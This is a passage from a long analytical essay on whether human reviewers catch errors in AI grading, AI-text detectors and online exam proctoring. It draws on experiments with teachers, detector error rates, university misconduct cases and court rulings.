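Other experiments seem to show people trusting machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Some of the forecasts were about how well business school applicants would do as students. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

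Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They generally moved further toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight.

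Some of the difference may therefore come from whether people had seen the model make mistakes and what they were comparing it with. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants avoided a model after watching it make mistakes, while most of Logg and colleagues' participants had seen none. Similarly, a teacher who has just found an absurd comment in one of Markly's drafts may trust it less than a teacher using it for the first time. An experienced examiner also compares the software with her own judgement, which she may have good reason to prefer.

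Neither tendency is a mistake in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person's general readiness to accept AI advice separately from their ability to tell good advice from bad. In that model, someone who is about as accurate as the AI does best with no leaning either way. Leaning toward acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate and can do harm when the person is. An examiner who judges essays better than the software may be right to reject its marks readily, and a new teaching assistant may be right to accept most of them.

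Aversion and automation bias can also occur in the same person. Skitka's students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. A teacher may say in a survey that she distrusts AI marking, then approve a wrong grade late in the evening, near the end of a pile of scripts. Asking teachers whether they trust a marking tool is therefore a poor way to find out how they handle its mistakes.

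## Do teachers correct wrong AI marks?

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed wrong marks to 1,339 working teachers in Greece, varied who had supposedly given them, and recorded the marks the teachers settled on. Teachers left much of the error in place whoever they thought had made it. When the mark was too low, they corrected less of the error if they believed an AI had made it. When the mark was too high, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

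### The Greek experiment

Each teacher took a short online survey and saw one exercise in their own field, such as mathematics or ancient Greek. They saw a student's five answers and a list of which were correct. They also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, labeled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was three points too low. Others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was three points too high. Each teacher then entered a mark from 0 to 10.

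No AI marked the work; the researchers devised the errors with a small group that included three educators, and checked that ChatGPT made similar ones. The work and the mark of 5 were the same under both labels, so any difference beyond chance must come from what teachers believed about the source.

The outcome was how far the teacher's mark was from the fair mark of 8. A teacher who kept the harsh 5 was 3 points off, and one who raised it to 7 was 1 point off.

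| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

Goulas and colleagues report that when the mark was harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label. That figure is based on a difference adjusted for teachers' subject, county, experience and usual leniency, among other things. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.200, or 14%. The result held in several checks, including moving the fair mark up or down by a point.

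The average marks don't show how many teachers corrected the harsh 5. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given an 8, the averages would mean that the AI label led about seven to ten more teachers in every 100 to keep the 5. But the averages would be the same if most teachers raised the mark, and raised it a little less when it was labelled as the AI's.

The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, or a larger effect in the opposite direction. Goulas and colleagues tested whether the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones, and report a significant difference. The two rows of the table support this less strongly. If they are treated as independent, the effects differ by about 0.41, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. The evidence that teachers defer to harsh AI marks is therefore stronger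 than the evidence that they treat harsh and lenient ones differently.

### How much the label explains

When the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' final marks were still 1.384 points from the fair mark on average, or 46% of the original three-point error. When it was labelled as an AI's, 53% of the error remained. More than four-fifths of that remaining error would therefore probably have persisted if the mark had been labelled as a colleague's.

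Some of that shared error may be due to anchoring, and some to carelessness, since the teachers were anonymous volunteers rewarded with a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Some teachers may also have disagreed about the fair mark. For example, a maths teacher might give a 7 for four correct answers if the fifth showed a serious misunderstanding.

Disagreement of this kind could also explain why teachers left more of the lenient error uncorrected than of the harsh one, whichever label they saw. Many teachers may hesitate to give a student 2 out of 10. Goulas and colleagues write that scepticism about lenient AI marks leads teachers to "fully close the gap". They can only mean the gap between the two labels, because teachers who saw a lenient AI mark still gave marks 1.8 points from the fair one.

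The experiment had no group of teachers who marked without seeing a suggested mark, so it cannot measure how strongly the suggestions anchored teachers' marks. If such teachers would have been 0.9 points off when the fair mark was 8, a colleague's 5 would have added about 0.5 points of error, and the AI label another 0.2. If they would have been 1.4 points off anyway, the colleague's 5 added nothing. Goulas and colleagues describe teachers as anchoring strongly on the suggested mark, which is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it.

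The task was also much easier than ordinary marking, where a teacher first has to find the mistakes in the script. These reviewers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. They had nearly all the information they needed, so their failures mostly concern the third premise of the argument for a human check, that the reviewer will act against the system. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness in a classroom might make teachers rely more on an AI or judge more independently.

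Each teacher also judged only one script, and no real student received the mark. A teacher who expects to face a disappointed student has more reason to get the mark right. Because every suggested mark was wrong, the experiment could not measure how often teachers override correct marks. A teacher who distrusts every suggestion would have looked like a good reviewer here, but might change many correct marks to wrong ones in a real class.

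### Which teachers deferred most

When the mark was harsh, the AI label affected some groups of teachers more than others. It added 0.463 points of error among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and indistinguishable from zero for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those less confident with technology. It was somewhat larger for men than for women, but the difference was not significant.

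In the study behind Monash University's press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the subgroup estimates compare how a group of teachers treated an AI's mark with how the same group treated a colleague's. They do not establish the press release's claim that younger, highly qualified and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

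Suppose younger teachers finished 1.2 points from the fair mark with a colleague's label and about 1.7 with the AI label, while older teachers finished 1.8 points away with both. The label would have affected only the younger teachers, but the older ones would have left more of the AI's error uncorrected. (These levels are invented, because the published estimates give only the differences.)

A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap in some comparisons, including the one by age, and advise caution. A school would be unwise to rely on this evidence to choose older teachers to check its AI marks.

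### Did the AI seem more capable?

After entering their mark, teachers rated the original grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood the grader's reasons. They rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's for both harsh and lenient marks, although the difference was smaller for harsh ones. This is hard to reconcile with Goulas and colleagues' conclusion that teachers left harsh AI marks in place largely because the AI seemed more capable.

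The conclusion comes from a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor. In its simplest form, it multiplies two numbers:

effect through ability = *a* × *b*.

Here *a* is the change in the ability rating when the label says AI instead of colleague, and *b* is the extra error a teacher leaves uncorrected for each point of rated ability. Goulas and colleagues estimate the product *ab* at 0.218 points for harsh marks, which they report as 73% of the label's effect.

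A positive product requires *a* and *b* to have the same sign. If teachers rated the AI as less able, *a* is negative, so *b* must be negative too. That would mean teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error uncorrected, which is the opposite of deferring to a grader because it seems able. If *a* is positive, the explanation makes sense, but then teachers must have rated the AI as more able, which contradicts the reported ratings.

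Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent, which could explain why the AI's disadvantage shrank when its mark was harsh. But a smaller disadvantage would still mean that teachers trusted a human colleague's judgement more than the AI's, so it cannot explain why they corrected the AI less.

The same contradiction appears in news coverage. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that teachers rated the AI as less competent, but then says they deferred to it because they saw it as highly capable.

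Teachers rated the grader after giving their mark, which adds to the uncertainty. A teacher who had just raised a 5 to an 8 may have rated the grader poorly because of that correction. The analysis also attributes 47% of the effect to perceived responsibility, and this and the 73% for ability add up to 120%. The shares overlap because the researchers analysed each rating separately, and teachers who gave a high rating on one tended to do so on others. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The effect of the label on harsh marks doesn't depend on the ratings, because the labels were assigned at random.

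### Do teachers trust AI more than colleagues?

The headline of Monash University's press release says that people are more likely to trust AI than humans, and the release omits the result for lenient marks. EducationHQ also reported that teachers were more likely to accept an unfair grade from AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* did mention that the label made no detectable difference when marks were lenient.

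On average, the teachers were somewhat reluctant to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5) and leaned towards seeing it as ethically unacceptable (−1.33). Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, so they did not object to AI in general. Many of those who explained their reservations worried that an AI would grade without information about a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances.

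The experiment does not show greater reliance on AI overall, either. Averaged over harsh and lenient marks, the label's effect is about 0.10 points, with an interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.37 if the two estimates are independent. The original plan was to measure something like this average. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the trial's public registration, described two groups of 300 teachers and proposed to measure how close their marks came to the first grader's. It did not mention separate analyses of harsh and lenient marks.

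Splitting the results by direction of error made sense, because a mark that is too low harms a student differently from one that is too high. But a result that appears in only one half of an experiment needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it.

Monash University's *AI blind spot* raises the question of whether people trust algorithms more than their own judgement. The experiment couldn't test this, because every teacher saw someone else's mark before marking the test exercise. In the experiment, Greek teachers corrected an AI's harsh mark slightly less than a colleague's, and on average they corrected neither fully.

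### Judgements with and without the AI's answer

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, included the comparison that the Greek experiment lacked. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Praise for a student's effort on a particular problem counted as effective, but "good job" on its own did not. Everyone judged 20 replies without help and 20 with GPT-4's answer on the screen. In further sets of 20, they also saw written reasons, highlighted phrases, or both. In each set, GPT-4 judged 16 replies correctly and four incorrectly.

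| Mistakes on the replies that GPT-4 got wrong | Tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Without GPT-4's answer | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| With its answer | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| With its answer and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

GPT-4's wrong answers clearly misled people. But tutors got about half of these replies wrong without any help, so most of the mistakes they made with the AI's answer on screen might have happened anyway. A school that found a teacher approving 66% of an AI's wrong answers would overestimate the harm if it attributed all of those approvals to automation bias.

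The averages also show that tutors who saw GPT-4's answer corrected 34% of its wrong answers and overturned about 21% of its right ones, two rates that could not be calculated from the Greek experiment. Overall, these tutors were wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4 alone. At those rates of correction and overturning, their review would reduce errors only if GPT-4 were wrong more than about 38% of the time.

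Seeing GPT-4's answer mainly made tutors less willing to disagree with it. Without seeing it, they disagreed with GPT-4 on 48% of the replies it got wrong and 25% of those it got right, a *d′* (the measure of sensitivity) of about 0.6. When they saw its answer, *d′* was about 0.4. The drop is small and comes from group averages, so it is only weak evidence that seeing the answer also made tutors worse at spotting mistakes.

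Written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow a wrong answer, but highlighted phrases did not. Tutors spent about ten seconds on each reply when they had reasons to read, compared with six when they saw only the answer, but the extra time did not make them more critical. This suggests that a fluent justification for a wrong mark could make the mark harder for teachers to reject. The experiment used short replies from tutors, however, and teachers may have stronger views of their own about students' essays.

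### Markers who decide first

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied 697 applications for a teaching fellowship in Ghana. Each application had six short essays, which staff or former fellows of the organisation that ran the programme graded from 1 to 5. For some applications, the evaluator entered a grade, saw GPT-4's grade and then entered a final one.

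The graders did not seem to accept GPT-4's grades automatically. When GPT-4 disagreed with their first grade, their final grade still differed from GPT-4's in 80.6% of cases. They changed their grade in only 28.5% of these cases, often moving just part of the way toward GPT-4's.

Evaluators revised their own grade 62% of the time when GPT-4's was lower, compared with 23% when it was higher. As in the Greek study, a severe AI seems to have had more influence than a generous one. However, GPT-4 usually graded more generously than the evaluators, so they may have reasonably taken an unusually low grade from it as a warning. The study also did not test whether evaluators would have responded the same way to a second human's grade.

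Overriding the AI so often does not seem to have helped. The essays had no correct mark to check grades against, and two evaluators working independently gave the same grade only 44% of the time. But the organisation later assessed successful applicants in person, using different evaluators who did not know how each had been selected. About 21% of applicants received an offer when people alone had graded their essays, about 25% when people had graded with GPT-4's help, and about 38% when GPT-4 alone had graded them. The first two figures are not distinguishable from each other.

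Some of GPT-4's advantage came from its generous grading, which meant that more applicants reached the assessment. Comparing only the 50 highest-ranked applicants under each method removes this effect. GPT-4 alone still did better than people alone, but the difference between GPT-4 alone and people with its help was no longer statistically significant. So the organisation probably missed some good candidates because evaluators overrode GPT-4, but the evidence is not conclusive.

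The evaluators did take apparent AI authorship into account, which GPT-4 did not. They overrode GPT-4 more often when a detector classed an essay as AI-written, and they became more sceptical of such essays as they gained experience. Awuah and colleagues treat this as a departure from the official criteria, which did not tell evaluators to mark these essays down. An organisation that values an applicant's own effort might see it as a reason to change the criteria.

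Reviewers who decide on a mark before seeing the AI's can compare the two, but they may also defend their own. Deciding first slowed grading in Ghana, where an essay took 13% to 17% longer to grade with the AI's help. A teacher who marks a whole class's work before opening the AI's marks saves no time on the marking itself.

In the study by Awuah and colleagues, every evaluator who saw GPT-4's grade had already entered their own, so the study did not test whether the order of the two grades made a difference. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, compared the two orders with 59 student teachers. Each predicted 25 students' final grades from facts such as earlier grades and absences. Half saw the AI's prediction before making their own, and half saw it afterwards and could revise.

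The two groups' errors did not differ significantly, although participants who decided first were less confident in their final answers. The study was small, and its task was unlike marking. A student's earlier grades already predict the final grade well, so participants may have needed the AI less than someone judging an unfamiliar essay would.

Marking tools often show their suggestion first, as Ren does. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes another example, FeedbackWriter, which researchers tested with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants. The tool drafted comments and assessed whether an essay met each requirement. The assistants could accept or reject its assessments, edit the comments or write their own.

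### What teachers say they do

Teachers who have used AI marking in their own classes often describe themselves as cautious. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried the Colleague AI platform with their students. The teachers valued its written comments as a first draft but distrusted its scores.

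The teachers had specific reasons. A marine biology teacher set an assignment worth 10 points, and the software scored some students out of 20. An engineering teacher found that the software deducted points for things not in the marking criteria. An English teacher's students asked whether their grades were accurate, because the comments were positive but the scores were low.

According to the platform's logs, AI had graded a median of 92.2% of submitted work per class. This figure counts work the software graded, whether a teacher or a student requested the grade, so it doesn't contradict what the teachers said. It doesn't measure how many of those grades teachers kept, or how many of the wrong ones they changed.

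These teachers and the Greek ones could both be describing themselves honestly. A teacher who thinks an AI mark of 5 is too low and raises it to 6.5 has treated the mark as provisional, and she may well remember overruling the AI. But if the fair mark was 8, she has corrected only half of the error. She would count as a sceptic in a survey and as someone who under-corrected in the Greek experiment.

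Teachers can report only the mistakes they noticed. A score out of 20 on a ten-point assignment is hard to miss, and a teacher who catches several errors like that may conclude that she checks carefully, even if she missed a plausible 6 that should have been a 7. Researchers can count the missed errors if they plant the errors themselves.

The circumstances also differed. The American teachers had joined a project to help develop the platform, discussed it with researchers every week and had to return the marks to students they knew, all of which would encourage careful checking. The Greek teachers marked one invented script, and no student would receive the mark. Real marking probably lies somewhere between the two, because students care about the result but teachers don't have weekly discussions with researchers.

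### Trials that could fill the gaps

Two further trials include teachers who mark without AI. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), the registration for one of them, describes a plan to recruit about 1,500 teachers to mark several short pieces of work. They would see no suggestion, an AI's suggested grade, or the same grade with a reason and some background. Some suggested grades would be right and others wrong, so the trial could show how many wrong grades teachers correct, how many right ones they change, and how they would have marked without AI.

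The other trial uses real handwritten scripts. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned for 1,000 teachers to mark without AI, 1,000 with an ordinary chatbot, and 1,000 with an assistant trained to give either fair or harsh guidance. They also vary the student's name to find out whether AI reduces or increases any bias teachers already have. The registration does not include a lenient assistant, so the trial would not test whether teachers treat generous and severe advice differently.

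The first trial was due to end in January 2026 and the second in July, but neither appears to have published results by early October. Neither registration includes marks attributed to a colleague, so if teachers move their marks toward a wrong AI mark, these trials alone will not show whether they would move them as far toward a colleague's wrong mark.

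## Cheating flags: when the reviewer has little to check the machine against

The Greek teachers who kept a wrong mark of 5 could have found the right one by counting correct answers, but a lecturer who sees a detector's estimate that software wrote 84% of a student's essay has no similar way to check it. Cheating flags are therefore a hard test of the first two premises of the argument for a human check, which are that a person could recognise a wrong output and has the information and time to do so. AI-text detectors give the reviewer too little information. Remote exam monitoring provides a recording, but watching it takes time, and the cheating may have happened out of view.

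### What a detector gives the reviewer

A detector looks for wording patterns typical of AI. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classes each text as AI-written, human or mixed, with a level of confidence. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use, can report a percentage and highlight the passages it attributes to AI. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) lists several possible meanings of a "98% AI-generated" result, including the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, and the share of the text that looks like AI. The difference matters more for middling scores, because 30% might mean that AI probably did not write the essay or that it wrote about a third of it.

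Plagiarism reports are easier to check than AI detection results because they identify a source that the lecturer can compare with the essay. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that an AI detector cannot cite evidence in this way, so nobody can cross-check its result. A paramedic student at Australian Catholic University (ACU) asked for additional evidence after an AI detection report highlighted 84% of an essay. According to *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), the university sent back the same essay without the highlighting.

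If the reviewer's verdict depends only on the score, the review adds no information. With *S* for the score and *V* for the verdict,

P(AI-written | *S*, *V*) = P(AI-written | *S*).

For example, a panel that upholds every flag with a score above 90% and dismisses the rest only raises the detector's threshold to 90%. Among essays with the same score, it dismisses correct and false flags at the same rate, so its *d′* for those essays is zero.

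Reading the essay helps a little. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to judge up to 100 application essays each, about half of them probably AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI-written one as more AI-like about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had labelled 67.8% the same way, so an officer's suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay had that label. But the experiment used GPTZero's labels as the answer key, so it measured how well the officers agreed with a detector. A lecturer who has already seen the detector's score will also find it hard to form a separate impression.

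### How many flags are right

Suppose 1,000 students submit essays, and a detector finds 80% of the AI-written ones but also flags 2% of the others. If *p* is the share of essays that AI wrote, then

share of flags that are right = 0.8*p* / [0.8*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)].

If AI wrote 100 of the essays, the detector flags 80 of them and 18 of the other 900, so about 82% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote only 20, it flags 16 of them and about 20 of the other 980, so only 45% of its flags are correct. The number of false flags hardly changes, because most students wrote their own essays in both cases, while the number of correct flags falls by four-fifths.

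| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if the false alarm rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 45% | 89% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 67% |

The lecturer sees the same kind of report in every row and rarely knows which row describes the class. If a flag has a 45% chance of being right and the lecturer's own suspicion doubles the odds, the chance rises to about 62%. Even that increase depends on the lecturer and the detector making unrelated mistakes, although both react to the same prose.

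According to UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, Turnitin reported that 10% of the Australian university assignments it examined contained more than 80% AI-written text. This gives a rough idea of the current base rate, but it is the detector's own count, so it includes any false alarms and omits any AI-written text the detector missed. UTS also warns that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed. If half of the 100 AI-written essays in the example came from courses that allow AI, only 40 of the 98 flags would identify a broken rule, even though the detector correctly identified AI-written text in 80 cases.

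False alarms also add up over a degree. If the errors are independent, a student who submits 30 essays to a detector with a 2% false alarm rate has a 45% chance of at least one false flag. But the errors may well not be independent. A detector that reacts to a student's style will flag that student repeatedly, so a second flag is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

### What newer tests of detectors show

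The best-known finding about detector errors comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so the detectors flagged fewer essays when AI had actually helped with them. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that these results may not apply to current systems, but people still use the results as if they did. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites the 61% in arguing that British universities should stop relying on detectors as their main evidence.

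Current commercial detectors seem much less likely to flag text that people wrote without AI. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and they found no sign of more false alarms for international applicants or for those who had taken English tests. They counted only GPTZero's high-confidence flags, so a university that acts on weaker flags should expect more errors.

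Two smaller tests had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false alarms from GPTZero or its competitor Pangram on 200 human texts, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found none on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. With samples of this size, the true rates could be as high as about 1.5% and 1% respectively, and neither sample consisted of student essays.

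How often a detector wrongly flags human writing depends heavily on which detector is used. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged almost none of them, another flagged a quarter, and several flagged nearly all. These were mostly research tools, so the results are weak evidence about GPTZero or Turnitin. But a university that buys or downloads "an AI detector" cannot assume that good results for one product apply to another. There is even less evidence on autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley found that a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones, but that detector was a 2019 model designed to recognise text from GPT-2.

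Edited text is now a bigger problem. Karr and colleagues had Gemini, Google's AI model, improve the prose of 642 abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They describe this as a stand-in for editing that a university might permit. That description is somewhat generous, because they told Gemini to rewrite the abstracts and did not limit the changes to grammar. Still, Pangram also flagged about 97% of abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch, so a lecturer can infer little from a flag about whether a student had help with the wording or did none of the writing.

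Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry ones. They suggest that errors depend on style, but real AI use may explain much of the gap, since neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

Students who want to hide their use of AI can run the text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of the AI versions after one such program had rewritten them. If all 100 AI users in the earlier example did this and the detector found four of them, it would still flag 18 honest students, so about 18% of its flags would be right.

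International students may therefore attract more flags even if detectors no longer misclassify the students' own writing as AI-generated. In the latest admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. That programme banned AI, but many courses allow students to use it for help with language. In those courses, a panel has to find out what the student used AI for, which a detector cannot determine.

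### Australian Catholic University in 2024

ACU had a sensible rule on paper. When it introduced a new system for misconduct cases in April 2024, it told staff it would not accept a case if Turnitin's flag was the only sign of AI use, according to ACU's *Introducing SAMMS*. Staff had to look for other signs, such as false references or an essay that did not address the question. ACU advised extreme caution with scores below 20%, and later reminded staff that it would dismiss cases that had no further evidence.

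A false reference is useful evidence because a lecturer can look it up. But documents that the Australian broadcaster ABC obtained suggest that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Students said they had to prove their innocence. Integrity officers asked for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The paramedic student submitted dozens of pages. Deputy vice-chancellor Tania Broadley said that the university immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin, which is hard to reconcile with that student's account.

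The nearly 6,000 cases ACU recorded were referrals, about 90% of them related to AI. Broadley disputed the total and said that about half of all confirmed breaches involved AI. Some news outlets misreported the cases as 6,000 wrongly accused students.

These percentages are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else, so the university could have confirmed at most about 600 breaches of other kinds. If AI accounted for half of all confirmed breaches, confirmed AI breaches also numbered at most about 600, or 11% of the AI referrals. Yet the university says it dismissed only a quarter of referrals. The documents may have overstated the AI cases, as Broadley's objection suggests, or the university may have settled many as minor poor practice. Some AI referrals may also have ended in a different finding. The dismissal rate is not the detector's error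 rate, because a panel may dismiss a correct flag for lack of proof or uphold a false one.

ACU switched off Turnitin's AI indicator on 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot. Staff can still report suspected AI use but must provide supporting evidence, according to ACU (2025). Broadley said that investigations had become faster and that staff and students had received new training. Students were still complaining about accusations that September, when one wrote online about a dispute over whether AI had invented a patient's heart rate.

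Aformeziem reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada and Curtin University in Australia have also dropped Turnitin's detector. This removes one source of false flags, but lecturers will still have suspicions. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied never screened essays with a detector. Even so, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjusting for the rest of the application. In the experiment, officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. Applicants may have differed in ways the data did not capture, but if readers penalised suspected AI use, they did so without making an accusation that the applicant could answer.

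### What an ombudsman and a court decided

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles complaints from higher education students in England and Wales. In July 2025 it published six cases involving suspected AI use. In one, described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a university gave an autistic student a mark of zero after a detector flagged an essay. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted the student wrote without AI.

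Besides reading the score, the disciplinary panel examined the essay and compared it with the student's other work. But it did not properly consider the student's plans and notes, and did not share all the work it used for comparison. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. In a second case, a postgraduate whose essay contained false references supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university upheld the allegation without showing how it had weighed this material, but agreed to start again after the OIA raised concerns.

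Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) describes a case with the roles reversed, in which an MBA student used a detector to argue that AI had written part of the feedback on a dissertation. The university replied that such tools do not give conclusive results and that the marker had used a template. The OIA agreed that the marker's account of how they had worked deserved more weight than the detector's result, and students accused of using AI usually ask for their own accounts to be treated the same way.

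In January 2026, a New York court annulled a finding of misconduct against Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University who is autistic. Turnitin had scored a history essay he submitted in his first year as 100% AI-generated. Newby said he had written it with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, reported him to the academic integrity officer, who found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

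Oelze then emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to look at the file and make its own decision. Instead, the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. The office's notice said that Oelze had found Newby responsible. The two people who handled the case each appear to have treated the other as the one who decided it.

Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) held that Oelze's email undermined the allegation, that the university had denied Newby an adviser, and that he had no meaningful appeal because the same person decided both the case and the appeal. She also criticised the officer for ignoring the results of two other detectors, which had classed the essay as human-written. According to Newsday, Adelphi argued that Turnitin was reliable and that Oelze had also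 relied on ten years of experience and the essay's content. The officer had told Newby that other faculty had reviewed the evidence.

The ombudsman and the judge ruled on how the universities had reached their decisions, not on who had written the essays. Because students chose to pursue them, these cases do not show how common such failures are. The extra detector results in the Newby case were weak evidence because those programs analyzed only the same text. But the detectors disagreed, which should have prompted someone to look for evidence beyond the text.

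### Recordings that few people watch

Exam monitoring software records students through their camera and microphone while they take a test at home, and may also track their computer activity. Proctorio, one such program, gives each student a suspicion level from 0 to 100, counts abnormalities and marks when they occurred in the recording. A reviewer can watch those moments and see that a student flagged for strange movements was only rubbing their eyes. These false alarms are therefore much easier to correct than those from a detector.

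Human review of cheating flags works only if reviewers watch the recordings. ProctorU, an American exam monitoring company, used to sell a cheap service in which software flagged suspicious behaviour and the institution was left to review it. According to Inside Higher Ed, reviewing the flags was a condition of sale. In May 2021 the company announced that it was ending the service. It said that institutions did not review sessions consistently, that the flags could unfairly implicate students, and that checking them gave instructors too much work (ProctorU, 2021). Institutions had reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions. An audit at the University of Iowa found that staff there had reviewed 14%.

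ProctorU had a commercial interest in these figures, since it also sold monitoring by trained people, but the Iowa audit makes them easier to believe. The company estimated that checking a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours. That is 3.6 minutes per student, so the instructor would have to skip most of each recording. If nobody watched the other 89% of flagged sessions, any cheating in them presumably went unpunished, unless instructors acted on the flags alone.

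Watching the recording does not help much when the cheating is off camera. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, describes an experiment with 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The researchers asked six students to cheat by methods they chose themselves, five to act nervously and 19 to take the test as usual. Staff who did not know which students were cheating reviewed the recordings.

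Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, and the reviewers caught one. She had received answers from a friend over a voice call, and the software had locked her out several times when she tried to switch screens. The reviewers cleared the other five, who had used methods such as hidden virtual computers, messages to friends and paper notes. They also suspected one of the 24 honest students.

The reviewers had planned to watch some recordings in full, but found this so boring that they switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had marked. They only spot-checked students with low scores. A reviewer who checks only what the software flags is likely to miss the same cheating it misses. But more careful viewing might not have helped much, because laptop cameras did not show what students were doing below the chest. Bergmans and colleagues adjusted Proctorio's settings after learning who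 had cheated, and still could not get three of the six cheaters into the most suspicious fifth of the class.

With only six cheaters, these results are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 40%. The cheaters were also unusually skilled, could plan together and were told to focus on technical methods. Ordinary students might be easier to catch, and the software may have improved since Bergmans and colleagues published their results in 2021. Monitoring may also deter cheating that it would not detect. Most of the Twente students thought it would deter cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues cite a study in which average scores in two online courses fell by 10% to 20% after monitoring began. A university might reasonably use monitoring as a deterrent, but it should not treat an unflagged recording as evidence that a student was honest.

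### Making a flag the start of an inquiry

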